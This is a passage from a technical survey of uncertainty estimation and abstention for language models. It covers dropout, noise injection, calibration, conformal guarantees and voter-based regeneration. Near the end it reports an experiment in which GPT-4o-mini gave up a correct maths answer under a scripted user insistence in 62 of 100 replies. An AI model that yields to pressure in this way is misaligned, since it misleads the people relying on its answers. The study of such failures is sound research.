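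The method takes the least compute when applied to a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, because the language model runs once and only the classifier runs T times. For the 4,096 activations of Llama-3-8B, a classifier with 256 units in its middle layer has about a million weights. Twenty passes through it take about 21 million multiplications, while the language model takes about 8 billion to process a single token. If the developer trained the classifier with dropout, it has also been trained to work with missing units.

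The activations stay the same in every pass, so all the variation comes from the classifier. A wide spread of scores means the classifier's training did not determine how to score the statement. As with ensembles of probes, the spread is only indirect evidence about the language model's knowledge.

The classifier can also be a separate model that reads text. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, to read a question, background information and a response, and estimate the probability that the response contains unsupported claims. They trained it on 21,000 examples from HaluEval, a benchmark of answers, dialogues and summaries in which ChatGPT wrote the faulty responses. On 4,500 test examples, one pass without dropout classified 91.3% correctly. Averaging 20 passes with dropout raised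 this to 93.2%.

AUROC rose only from 0.977 to 0.978, so averaging the passes hardly improved the ranking of responses. It mainly changed verdicts close to the threshold, and a better threshold for the single pass might have achieved some of the same gain. The gain came from the mean of the passes rather than their spread. When Chundru and Biswas combined the mean with the spread and two other signals, accuracy was 93.1% and AUROC fell to 0.960, which they blame on one of those two signals. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the spread identifies doubtful verdicts.

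Dropout also does not make a classifier work well on unfamiliar material. On claims from biomedical papers, the detector trained on HaluEval had an AUROC of 0.515 and labelled nearly every claim as hallucinated. A model already trained on biomedical texts reached 0.808 after fine-tuning on 484 of these claims.

### Dropout in the language model itself

Switching off units in the language model tests the model's own processing more directly, but it can make the answers worse. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2026) measured this effect in 19 small models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Each model was fine-tuned on 800 true-or-false items and tested on another 200. In half the items, the model judged whether an answer to a factual question was correct, and in the other half, whether a sentence plausibly continued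 an everyday scene.

With dropout at the usual rate of 10%, 10 of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off. The worst case was a version of RoBERTa specialized in answering questions, whose accuracy fell from 0.735 to 0.497, about what guessing would score. DeBERTa-v3-base fell from 0.800 to 0.700.

Dropout reduced accuracy most on factual questions. At much higher dropout rates, of up to 60%, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points on these questions and by only one point on the everyday scenes. Caiado and Hahsler conclude that recall depends on stable internal representations, which dropout disrupts. But four of the five best models already scored close to chance on the everyday scenes at the usual rate, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. The factual questions also came with short extracts from a source text, so they tested reading as well as memory.

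The benchmark may also overstate the damage because Caiado and Hahsler scored each of 100 noisy passes separately and then averaged the accuracies. Monte Carlo dropout would average the predictions before scoring them, which would cancel some of the random errors. With only 200 test items, the smaller losses could also be due to chance. All 19 models had at most about 355 million parameters, less than a twentieth of the size of Llama-3-8B, so the results may not carry over to current systems.

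The method does not apply as designed to many current language models. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection* that the Llama models, among others, have no dropout layers. Gal and Ghahramani's argument applies only to networks trained with dropout, and a model trained without it has not learned to work with missing units. When Liu and colleagues switched off 1% of the outputs in the upper layers of such a model, its accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 70.1% to 67.5%.

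### Noise injection

Their substitute adds small random numbers to the activations and leaves every unit on. In the same test, accuracy with this noise was 70.8%, slightly higher than without it. The method needs no training and has four steps:

1. For each answer, the system draws a noise vector ε with one random number for each activation. Every number lies between 0 and a maximum α, and all values in that range are equally likely.
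2. While the model writes the answer, the system adds ε to the output of the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. It does this in roughly the top third of the layers, for example from layer 20 upwards in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B.
3. The model picks its tokens with the usual randomness. The noise stays the same until the answer is finished, so the whole answer comes from one slightly altered model.
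4. The system repeats this with new noise until it has ten answers, then measures how much they differ.

All the chosen layers share one noise vector because each layer adds its output to a running total, where separate noise from each layer would partly cancel. Over nine layers, shared noise makes the random variation in the total grow by a factor of nine, while separate noise would make it grow only by a factor of three, the square root of nine. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.2-3B had an AUROC of 0.765 without noise, 0.802 with separate noise and 0.827 with shared noise. The comparison used the same α for both kinds, so larger separate noise might have closed some of the gap.

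To measure the differences, Liu and colleagues use answer entropy. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, but p is the share of samples that end in a particular final answer, whatever reasoning led to it. In one of their problems, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, and the model must find the total. If two of three samples end in 3 and one ends in 4, the shares are 0.67 and 0.33, and the entropy is about 0.64 nats. Numbers and multiple-choice letters count as the same answer only if they match exactly. The system first groups free-form answers with similar meanings.

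The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong majority answers, first without noise and then with it. CSQA contains multiple-choice commonsense questions, and TriviaQA contains factual questions.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
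| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

Noise helped most on arithmetic. Liu and colleagues suggest that its effects build up over a long chain of reasoning, while a trivia answer is only a few words long. TriviaQA is the more relevant test for checking factual statements, and the gain there was about one point for Llama-3.2-3B and never more than two.

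Adding noise does more than make the answers more random. On GSM8K, raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, stopped improving the AUROC between 0.8 and 1.0, but adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 still improved it. Entropy from noise alone and entropy from temperature alone had a correlation of 0.58, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

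Like repeated sampling, a test that adds noise can miss a falsehood the model has stored firmly. The size of the noise also matters. Liu and colleagues chose the noise size, α, from six values between 0.01 and 0.11, using separate validation questions for each model and dataset. When they used a single setting, scaled to the size of the activations, for all of Llama-3.2-3B's questions, the AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.827 to 0.799.

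### Choosing which weights to vary

Noise injection disturbs all the activations in a layer by similar amounts, whether or not the training data left any doubt about them. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, instead use the training data to decide how to vary the network's weights. They measure the curvature of the loss (the network's average error on those data), or how sharply it rises as the weights change. The loss rises steeply in some directions, where the data allow only small changes, and barely rises in others.

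Their method builds on the Laplace approximation, which treats the loss around the trained weights as a simple bowl. The full table of curvatures has one row and one column for every weight, far too many to store for a large network, so Edeling and Coveney keep only the few steepest directions. They find these by repeatedly multiplying the table by a vector, which they can do without ever writing the table out. Along direction j, the variance of the weights is

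σ_j² = 1 / (βλ_j + 1/σ₀²)

where λ_j is the curvature, σ₀² is the variance assumed before seeing any data, and β determines how much the data count. The system then draws random changes along these directions, adds them to the trained weights, and runs each altered network. The spread of the outputs is the uncertainty.

In standard Bayesian statistics, β grows with the number of training examples. If λ_j is 2, σ₀² is 1 and β equals the number of examples, the variance is about 0.01 with 50 examples and 0.0005 with 1,000. Edeling and Coveney prefer a β that does not depend on the number of examples. If β is 1, the variance is 0.33 in both cases.

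They thus deliberately give up the shrinking that Osband and colleagues found missing from dropout, because with the standard β the steepest directions hardly vary and the method has to add many flat ones to produce enough spread. Large changes along flat directions can distort the network's predictions. In a test on the strength of concrete, using a network with about a million weights, intervals meant to contain 90% of the measured values did so with only three directions. With the standard β, they contained about 60% even with 50 directions. The researchers chose the number of directions by checking the intervals against held-out measurements. The intervals are reliable because of this check, and their width does not show how much data the network has seen.

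The model most like a chatbot that Edeling and Coveney tested was a network with 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. With its weights unchanged, 8,692 of 10,000 strings were valid molecules. With the preferred β, varying the weights along one direction reduced this to 6,863, and varying them along three reduced it to 4,435. The standard β left the output almost unchanged. Edeling and Coveney did not test whether the spread could identify invalid molecules, and they leave fine-tuned language models to future work. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026), an article by a co-author of Coveney's, notes that nobody has yet shown that the method detects a chatbot's hallucinations. An earlier method, Laplace-LoRA, applies the Laplace approximation to language models, but only to the small set of weights added in fine-tuning. According to Edeling and Coveney, it makes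 the fine-tuned model's probabilities better calibrated.

### Cost compared with repeated sampling

Ordinary repeated sampling is the natural comparison, since it also runs the model several times and looks for disagreement.

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Computation for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Text | None | Ten answers |
| Noise injection | Activations | Choosing the noise size on marked questions | Ten answers |
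| Dropout in the language model | Whole network | Training with dropout | T runs of the language model |
| Dropout in a classifier | Activations or text | Training the classifier with dropout | T runs of the classifier |
| Varying weights along steep directions | Weights and training data | Finding the directions | One run for each altered set of weights |

Noise injection adds almost no time to sampling. Liu and colleagues noticed no delay, because a system can give each answer its own noise and still generate all ten in parallel. Altering the weights directly would require a separate run for each version of the model. Finding the steep directions takes additional computation, but the developer only has to do it once. Keeping three directions takes about 13 multiplications, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass through the network for every training example used. For the molecule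 network, Edeling and Coveney reduced the work by using only 93,000 of the 58.7 million training tokens.

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) rate Monte Carlo dropout as computationally demanding, and it requires full training with access to the network. They rate most methods based on agreement among sampled answers as needing low or medium amounts of computation, and many of these need only text. When they tested 21 methods on five models, Deg and EigV, two scores that measure how similar the sampled answers are, performed best overall. Most developers should therefore start with repeated sampling, and those who run an open model on reasoning tasks can add noise with little extra computation.

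Developers who can see only a model's text output can vary the prompt instead. Liu and colleagues also tried shuffling the worked examples in the prompt before each answer. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, shuffling raised the AUROC from 0.774 to 0.783, nearly as much as noise did, and combining the two raised it to 0.792. On GSM8K, shuffling alone did not help.

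## Setting the threshold for abstention

All of these methods produce a score, and the developer has to choose the score below which the system abstains. The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, and on how well the scores match the model's accuracy.

### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it scores on average

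p − k(1 − p)

which is zero or more when

p ≥ k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the system should answer whenever its confidence is at least 50%. A loss of 4 points raises the threshold to 80%, and a loss of 9 points raises it to 90%.

The rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. Chow. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give its general form: the system should abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. Abstaining usually has some cost, because the user still needs the answer. If it costs a points, the condition becomes

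p ≥ (k − a) / (1 + k)

With k = 4 and a = 1, the threshold falls from 80% to 60%. The penalty for abstaining can also vary between questions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets the penalty at 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and c(x) for abstaining on question x, so the system answers when its confidence exceeds 1 − c(x). A question about a drug dose could then have a higher threshold than one about a film.

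A system that judges whether a statement is true or false needs two thresholds. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for abstaining, the version of the rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) judges the statement true when its probability of being true is above 0.8, judges it false when that probability is below 0.2, and abstains in between. These regions correspond to positive belief, disbelief and being unsure, so the penalty for errors is one basis for choosing the thresholds ζ and ξ.

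The rule needs calibrated scores. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that it is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which they never are in practice. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining scores 0, so the threshold is 0.8. If a system is 90% confident in each of a group of answers but only 70% of them are right, the rule releases them all, and the system loses an average of 0.5 points per answer (0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5). Poor calibration does no harm, however, when the score and the true probability are on the same side of the threshold. A score of 0.96 for a true probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision, because both are above 0.8.

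### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a simple correction for overconfident scores. A model first computes a raw number z, called a logit, for each option and then converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the conversion:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer runs the model on held-out questions with known answers and picks the T that minimizes the average of −ln p for the correct answers.

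For example, suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.95 to statements of which only 80% are true. With two labels, the logits differ by 2.94 at a probability of 0.95 and by 1.39 at a probability of 0.80. Dividing the logits by a T of about 2.1 therefore turns 0.95 into 0.80. The same T turns 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.60 into 0.55.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, fitted T for four families of small open models before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers raters prefer. T rose in all four, for example from 2.19 to 3.57 in OLMo 3. The models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions grew by 9 percentage points on average, while their accuracy barely changed. Scaling with the new T reduced the calibration error to about the level that scaling had achieved before the training.

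Temperature scaling does not make a detector better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged when there are two labels and changes it only slightly when there are more. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that many calibration methods share this limit.

Calibration can decide whether a threshold based on the penalty for wrong answers works at all. Moon applied such a threshold to P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct. A wrong answer lost 3 points, which set the threshold at 0.75. With the raw scores, the models lost 0.40 points per question. Moon then recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the accuracy observed at similar scores without reversing their order. With the recalibrated scores, the models gained 0.05 points per question.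 The test was favourable because the marked answers used for recalibration came from the same set of questions.

### Reading a threshold from a risk-coverage curve

Often nobody can put a number on k, such as when the harm of an error and the nuisance of an abstention have no common unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek describe two alternatives. The developer can set a maximum error rate and have the model answer as many questions as that limit allows, or set a minimum coverage and keep errors as low as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a cut-off on the expected error. If the developer finds the cut-off by testing it on marked answers, only the order of the scores matters, so they do not have to be calibrated.

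The table ranks ten marked answers by confidence. Each row shows what happens if the system releases that answer and all those above it.

| Confidence | This answer | Coverage | Errors released | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.91 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.88 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.84 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.79 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
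| 0.72 | right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.61 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.55 | right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.42 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Plotting the error rate against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. To keep the error rate below 15%, the developer would choose a threshold of 0.72. The system would then answer seven questions, six of them correctly, and withhold two wrong answers and one right one. If a right answer scores 1 point and an error loses 4, a threshold of 0.91 is better, because the system would give three right answers and no errors, scoring 3 points instead of the 2 it would score at 0.72. A perfect ranking would put all seven right answers first, and the error rate would stay at zero up to 70% coverage.

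Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used such a curve to measure what a probe adds. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs each token through its layers four times instead of once. Kirin trained a linear probe on the model's activations just before the final-answer line, then used it to rank 614 new answers to synthetic logic questions. At 70% coverage, 92.6% of the released answers were right, compared with 88.4% when Kirin ranked the answers only by surface features, such as length and token probability. Among about 430 released answers, the probe reduced errors from about 50 to about 32.

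At 95% coverage, the difference was within the noise. An audit found that over half of the answers in one large batch had stated the correct conclusion before the final line, so the probe's score was often a check on a finished answer rather than a prediction. Kirin tested another probe on only the first 48 tokens of reasoning. This probe did not measurably improve abstention decisions once the system could use the agreement, length and token probabilities of several finished answers.

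### Conformal prediction

A threshold chosen from ten answers may owe a lot to luck. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. In the standard version, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, describe, a classifier returns a set of labels instead of a single one. Suppose the labels are true, false and neither, as in sAwMIL, and the developer will accept sets that miss the correct label 20% of the time:

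1. The classifier processes nine held-out statements whose correct labels the developer knows.
2. The error score of each statement is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.85.
3. With n statements and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.65.
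4. For a new statement, the set contains every label with an error score of at most 0.65, meaning a probability of at least 0.35.

If the classifier gives a new statement 0.84 for true, 0.11 for false and 0.05 for neither, the set is {true}. With 0.50 for true, 0.10 for false and 0.40 for neither, the set is {true, neither}. With 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the set is empty.

The set {true, neither} rules out disbelief, but the model may still have no grounds for the statement, so the system should not present it as plain fact. It could search for a source, add a hedge or abstain. If the set is {false}, it makes more sense to write a new draft. The set {true, false} may mean that the model has stored conflicting information, so the system could rephrase the question and ask again. If the set is empty, the system should abstain because no label fits well enough to meet the threshold. These responses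 are based on what the labels mean, and a developer would still have to test whether they reduce errors.

The guarantee works because a new statement's error score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions around the nine old scores, so it has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth. This requires the old and new statements to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. A small sample also can't guarantee a low miss rate. For a miss rate of 5%, the formula sets the threshold at the tenth score, but there are only nine, so the developer needs at least 19 examples.

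The guarantee applies to the sets, not to the statements that the system releases. Suppose 40 of 100 statements receive two or more labels that always include the correct one, and the other 60 receive a single label. All 20 permitted misses could then fall among those 60, making a third of the single-label verdicts wrong.

### Conformal abstention and its successors

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), by Yadkori and colleagues, adapted the idea to open-ended answers, using the agreement among a model's sampled answers as the confidence score. The system lowers its confidence threshold as far as it can while

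(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where "errors" is the number of the n held-out questions that it answers wrongly. With 99 questions and a limit of 10%, it can make up to nine errors. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next question also produces an error.

This guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. If the system answers only 30 of the 99 questions and gets nine wrong, the guarantee still holds, even though 30% of its answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that the error rate among the answers given is more useful, because anyone can see whether the system has answered.

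The error rate among the answers is harder to bound. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the standard proof requires a quantity that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. The number of errors meets this requirement, but the error rate can both rise and fall, as it does in the table of ten answers. The paper's own method has a weaker guarantee, which becomes exact only as the number of held-out questions grows without limit.

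*COIN* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold. They choose the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. In the table, one error in seven answers gives an error rate of 14%, but the 95% upper bound is 52%. With 100 errors in 700 answers, the rate is the same but the bound is about 17%. A developer who wants a strict limit therefore needs hundreds of marked answers.

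Trying many thresholds also makes it more likely that one of them meets the target by luck. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) offers two remedies. The developer can fix a list of thresholds in advance and divide the permitted chance of failure among them, for example 0.5% for each of ten thresholds instead of 5% for one. Or the developer can choose the threshold using one set of marked answers and compute the bound using another.

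Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to bound the share of right answers among those released:

share right = (overall accuracy × share of right answers kept) / coverage

Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and the system answers half of them while keeping 75% of the model's right answers. Then 0.6 × 0.75 / 0.5, or 90%, of the released answers are right. The formal version adds a small correction for the number of held-out questions, but it still treats the model's accuracy on those questions as its true accuracy, so the bound is less reliable with a small sample. Across six sets of questions, the best method tested averaged 75% correct among the answers given, so a guarantee can hold at an accuracy too low for many uses.

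*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a limited number of held-out questions to bound the error rate among answers. Its guarantee depends on a valid safety margin and holds on average over the held-out sets the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a poor threshold. With *COIN*'s type of guarantee, the developer chooses how small the chance of a poor threshold should be. Credal commitment needs no threshold, but it does not guarantee an error rate.

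### Averages, groups and harder questions

All these guarantees cover an average over questions like those in the held-out set. According to *SCOPE* (2026), which applies a similar bound to language models that judge other models' answers, the guarantee holds however weak the model is, provided that old and new questions are exchangeable. These guarantees do not give the chance that any particular statement is right, or apply separately to each group of questions.

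The next table shows both limits with invented numbers. The developer sets a threshold to keep errors below 5% on 1,000 questions, mostly about well-known people. Later, most users ask about obscure people, but the model, the detector and the threshold stay the same.

| Questions | Asked | Answered | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When setting the threshold: well-known people | 900 | 600 | 18 | 3% |
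| When setting the threshold: obscure people | 100 | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| When setting the threshold: all | 1,000 | 640 | 30 | 4.7% |
| Later: well-known people | 300 | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Later: obscure people | 700 | 280 | 84 | 30% |
| Later: all | 1,000 | 480 | 90 | 18.8% |

The system met its target at first, even though 30% of its answers about obscure people were wrong. When questions about obscure people became more common, the overall error rate rose to almost four times the target. A separate threshold for each group would prevent this, but it requires enough marked answers from every group. A talk announcement on Bay Area Science describes the same weakness in conformal methods that remove individual claims from an answer. The reliability of these methods may depend on the topic.

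Coverage also fell in this example, from 64% to 48%. A developer can see such a fall without marking any answers, so it is a useful warning. But it is unreliable, because harder questions do not always lower the scores.

Moon measured a real change of this kind by calibrating P(True) on TriviaQA with isotonic regression, then applying a threshold of 0.75 on PopQA, whose questions range from popular to obscure subjects. On average, the models answered 29% of the questions, and only about 52% of those answers were right, although the rule requires at least 75%. With a loss of 3 points for each error, they would have scored better by always abstaining. When calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the models were too cautious. They answered 11% of the questions and got about 89% of those right.

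A modest number of marked answers can be enough for calibration if they come from the right kind of question. With OLMo 3 and a threshold of 0.75, calibrating on 100 marked answers lost 0.04 points per question, while calibrating on 200 gained 0.02 and calibrating on 2,540 gained 0.04.

### Stating the rule to the model

A developer can put the scoring rule in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer, instead of applying a threshold from outside. Kalai and colleagues proposed a rule in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing and abstaining earns t points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being right exceeds t. Developers can also use such scores as rewards in training, but stating the rule in the prompt requires no training.

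Moon tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts contained only the rule, while others added an instruction to reply with just the answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
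| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line had a large effect on how often the models abstained, while changing t had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less often at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.5. Other wordings of the rule at t = 0.75 produced abstention rates between 10% and 35%, and permitting the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced a rate of 55%. A high abstention rate is therefore not evidence that a model is following the rule.

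The individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model with fixed beliefs that abstains on a question at a low threshold should also abstain on it at every higher one. Without the added line, one version of OLMo 3 broke this pattern on 40% of the questions. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 models scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

Moon tested whether the models failed because they could not estimate their chance of being right. He showed them their own answer, told them the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold t, averaging 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. However, two of the four model families gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the probability in the prompt, so for them the test does not fully separate poor estimates from a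 failure to apply the rule.

Larger open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, did little better. With the added line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by between −0.6 and +4.8 percentage points. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they too scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

An external threshold on recalibrated P(True) did change how many questions were answered, because the system applied t mechanically. It released answers to 46% of the questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, 71% of the released answers were right. With the added line in the prompt, the models answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right, but they scored lower overall because they withheld so many correct answers. At 0.75 the two approaches scored about the same. The external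 threshold had an advantage in these comparisons because it was calibrated on the same set of questions. When it was calibrated on TriviaQA instead, it did worse on PopQA at 0.75 than the prompt with the added line.

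## Regenerating rejected statements

If a draft scores below the threshold, the system doesn't have to abstain at once. It can discard the draft and let the model try again, in a loop with five steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. A detector scores the draft.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the system releases the draft.
4. If not, the system discards it, and the model writes a new one with fresh random choices of tokens.
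5. After a set number of rejected drafts, the system abstains.

### Why the number of tries needs a limit

Each new draft is another chance for an error to get past the detector. Suppose a detector passes 95% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones. Suppose also that 90% of the model's drafts are right when it has learned the answer to a question, and 2% are right when it hasn't. The table shows how often the system then gives a right or a wrong answer.

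| Tries allowed | Known question: right | Known question: wrong | Unknown question: right | Unknown question: wrong | Unknown question: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 9.8% | 88% |
| 2 | 97% | 1.1% | 3.6% | 18% | 78% |
| 5 | 99% | 1.2% | 7.5% | 39% | 54% |
| Unlimited | 99% | 1.2% | 16% | 84% | 0% |

The second try recovers most of the correct answers lost on the first. Further tries mainly replace abstentions with wrong answers on questions the model can't answer.

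Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for this. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, t the chance that a right draft passes and f the chance that a wrong one does. Any one draft then passes with probability v = tp + f(1 − p), and the chance of releasing a right answer within N tries is

(tp / v) × [1 − (1 − v)^N]

Replacing tp with f(1 − p) gives the chance of releasing a wrong answer. As N grows, the bracket approaches 1, so the share of right answers cannot exceed tp / v. For the unknown question, this limit is 0.019 / 0.117, or 16%.

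For a single question, the limit on tries doesn't change how often released answers are wrong. On the unknown question, 84% are wrong whether the system allows one try or a hundred. But the limit does change the error rate over a mixture of questions. With equal numbers of known and unknown questions, 11% of released answers are wrong with one try, 16% with two and 27% with five. The rate rises because 87% of the drafts that fail the first check come from unknown questions. A threshold that meets its target on first drafts, including one set by conformal prediction, can therefore miss it once the system redraws. Developers should set the threshold using the answers the whole loop releases.

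The best limit on the number of tries depends on the mix of known and unknown questions and on the penalty for errors. When a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, a model that knows 90% of the questions averages 0.76 points per question with a limit of two tries, compared with 0.70 with a limit of one or five. If it knows only half the questions, one try is best.

In real tests, too, later tries go mostly to questions the model can't answer. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right solution for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that when wrong answers carry a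 penalty, the best number of tries is often below ten.

Unknown questions also take the most computation. Without a limit, the average number of drafts is 1/v, which is 1.2 for the known question and 8.5 for the unknown one.

### Repeated checking with regeneration

A stricter check lowers f, the rate at which wrong drafts pass. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) have several checkers vote on each draft, a method they call repeated checking with regeneration. The checkers are copies of one language model that judge the draft with some randomness, so their verdicts can differ. If fewer than k of the n checkers disapprove, the system releases the draft. Otherwise the model writes a new one, with no limit on tries. The 2026 paper describes k as the number of approvals a draft needs, but its figures fit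 the rule in the 2024 version, which counts disapprovals.

Suppose each checker approves a certain draft with probability q, independently of the others. The draft passes if at most k − 1 checkers disapprove, which has the probability

P(q) = Σ C(n, i) (1 − q)^i q^(n − i), for i from 0 to k − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, and let P_bad and P_good be the chances that a bad and a good draft pass. The failure rate, meaning the share of released drafts that are bad, is

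b P_bad / (b P_bad + (1 − b) P_good)

The denominator is the chance that a draft passes, so the system needs on average 1 divided by this number of drafts. If one check costs c times as much as writing a draft, each draft costs 1 + nc including its checks. The average cost of a released answer, measured in unchecked drafts, is therefore

(1 + nc) / (b P_bad + (1 − b) P_good)

Watts and Sokol (2024) first tried this with GPT-3.5 models, on a task where a chatbot had to keep a secret. Of 50 sampled drafts, 11 failed to keep it. The checkers approved bad drafts 18.4% of the time and good ones 95.3% of the time, and a check cost 1.41 times as much as a draft. With n = 6 and k = 4, P_bad is 8% and P_good is almost 100%. The formulas predict that the failure rate falls from 22% to 2.2%, at about 12 times the cost of an unchecked draft.

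This model assumes that all bad drafts are equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that every checker approves the same fifth of the bad drafts and rejects the rest. Each checker still approves 20% of bad drafts, but 20% of bad drafts now pass the vote, compared with 10% if the votes were independent. Adding checkers doesn't lower that rate. Watts and Sokol therefore made another estimate, giving each of the 50 sampled drafts its own approval rate, and predicted a failure rate of 4.2%.

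The observed failure rate was 3.2%, or 32 bad drafts among 1,000 released. It falls between the two predictions partly by luck. The system wrote 1,137 drafts and rejected 137, only one of them wrongly, so it caught 136 of the 168 bad drafts and passed the other 32. It therefore passed 19% of the bad drafts, more than twice the 8% expected if the votes were independent. The failure rate stayed low because only 15% of the drafts were bad, compared with 22% in the sample. With 15%, the simple model would have predicted a failure rate of 1.4%.

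In the 2026 version, Watts and Sokol add a test with GPT-4o-mini. After the model solved a mathematics problem, they used a scripted reply to insist on a plausible wrong answer. Without checkers, the model's next reply was wrong 62 times out of 100. With six checkers and k = 4, 15.6% of the released replies were wrong, close to the predictions of 15.5% and 17.2%. This setup cost 6.6 times as much. Both experiments used a single prompt, and Watts and Sokol present them as a proof of concept.

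They also prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checks rises, if some good draft has a higher approval rate than every bad one. They extrapolate to one failure in a trillion at 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked draft. But samples of 50 or 100 drafts can't rule out a rare bad draft that nearly every checker approves. If the model hasn't learned the answer to a question, the condition may not hold. The checkers may approve "Portland" more often than Brenda Johnston's true birthplace, and a stricter vote would then favour the wrong answer.

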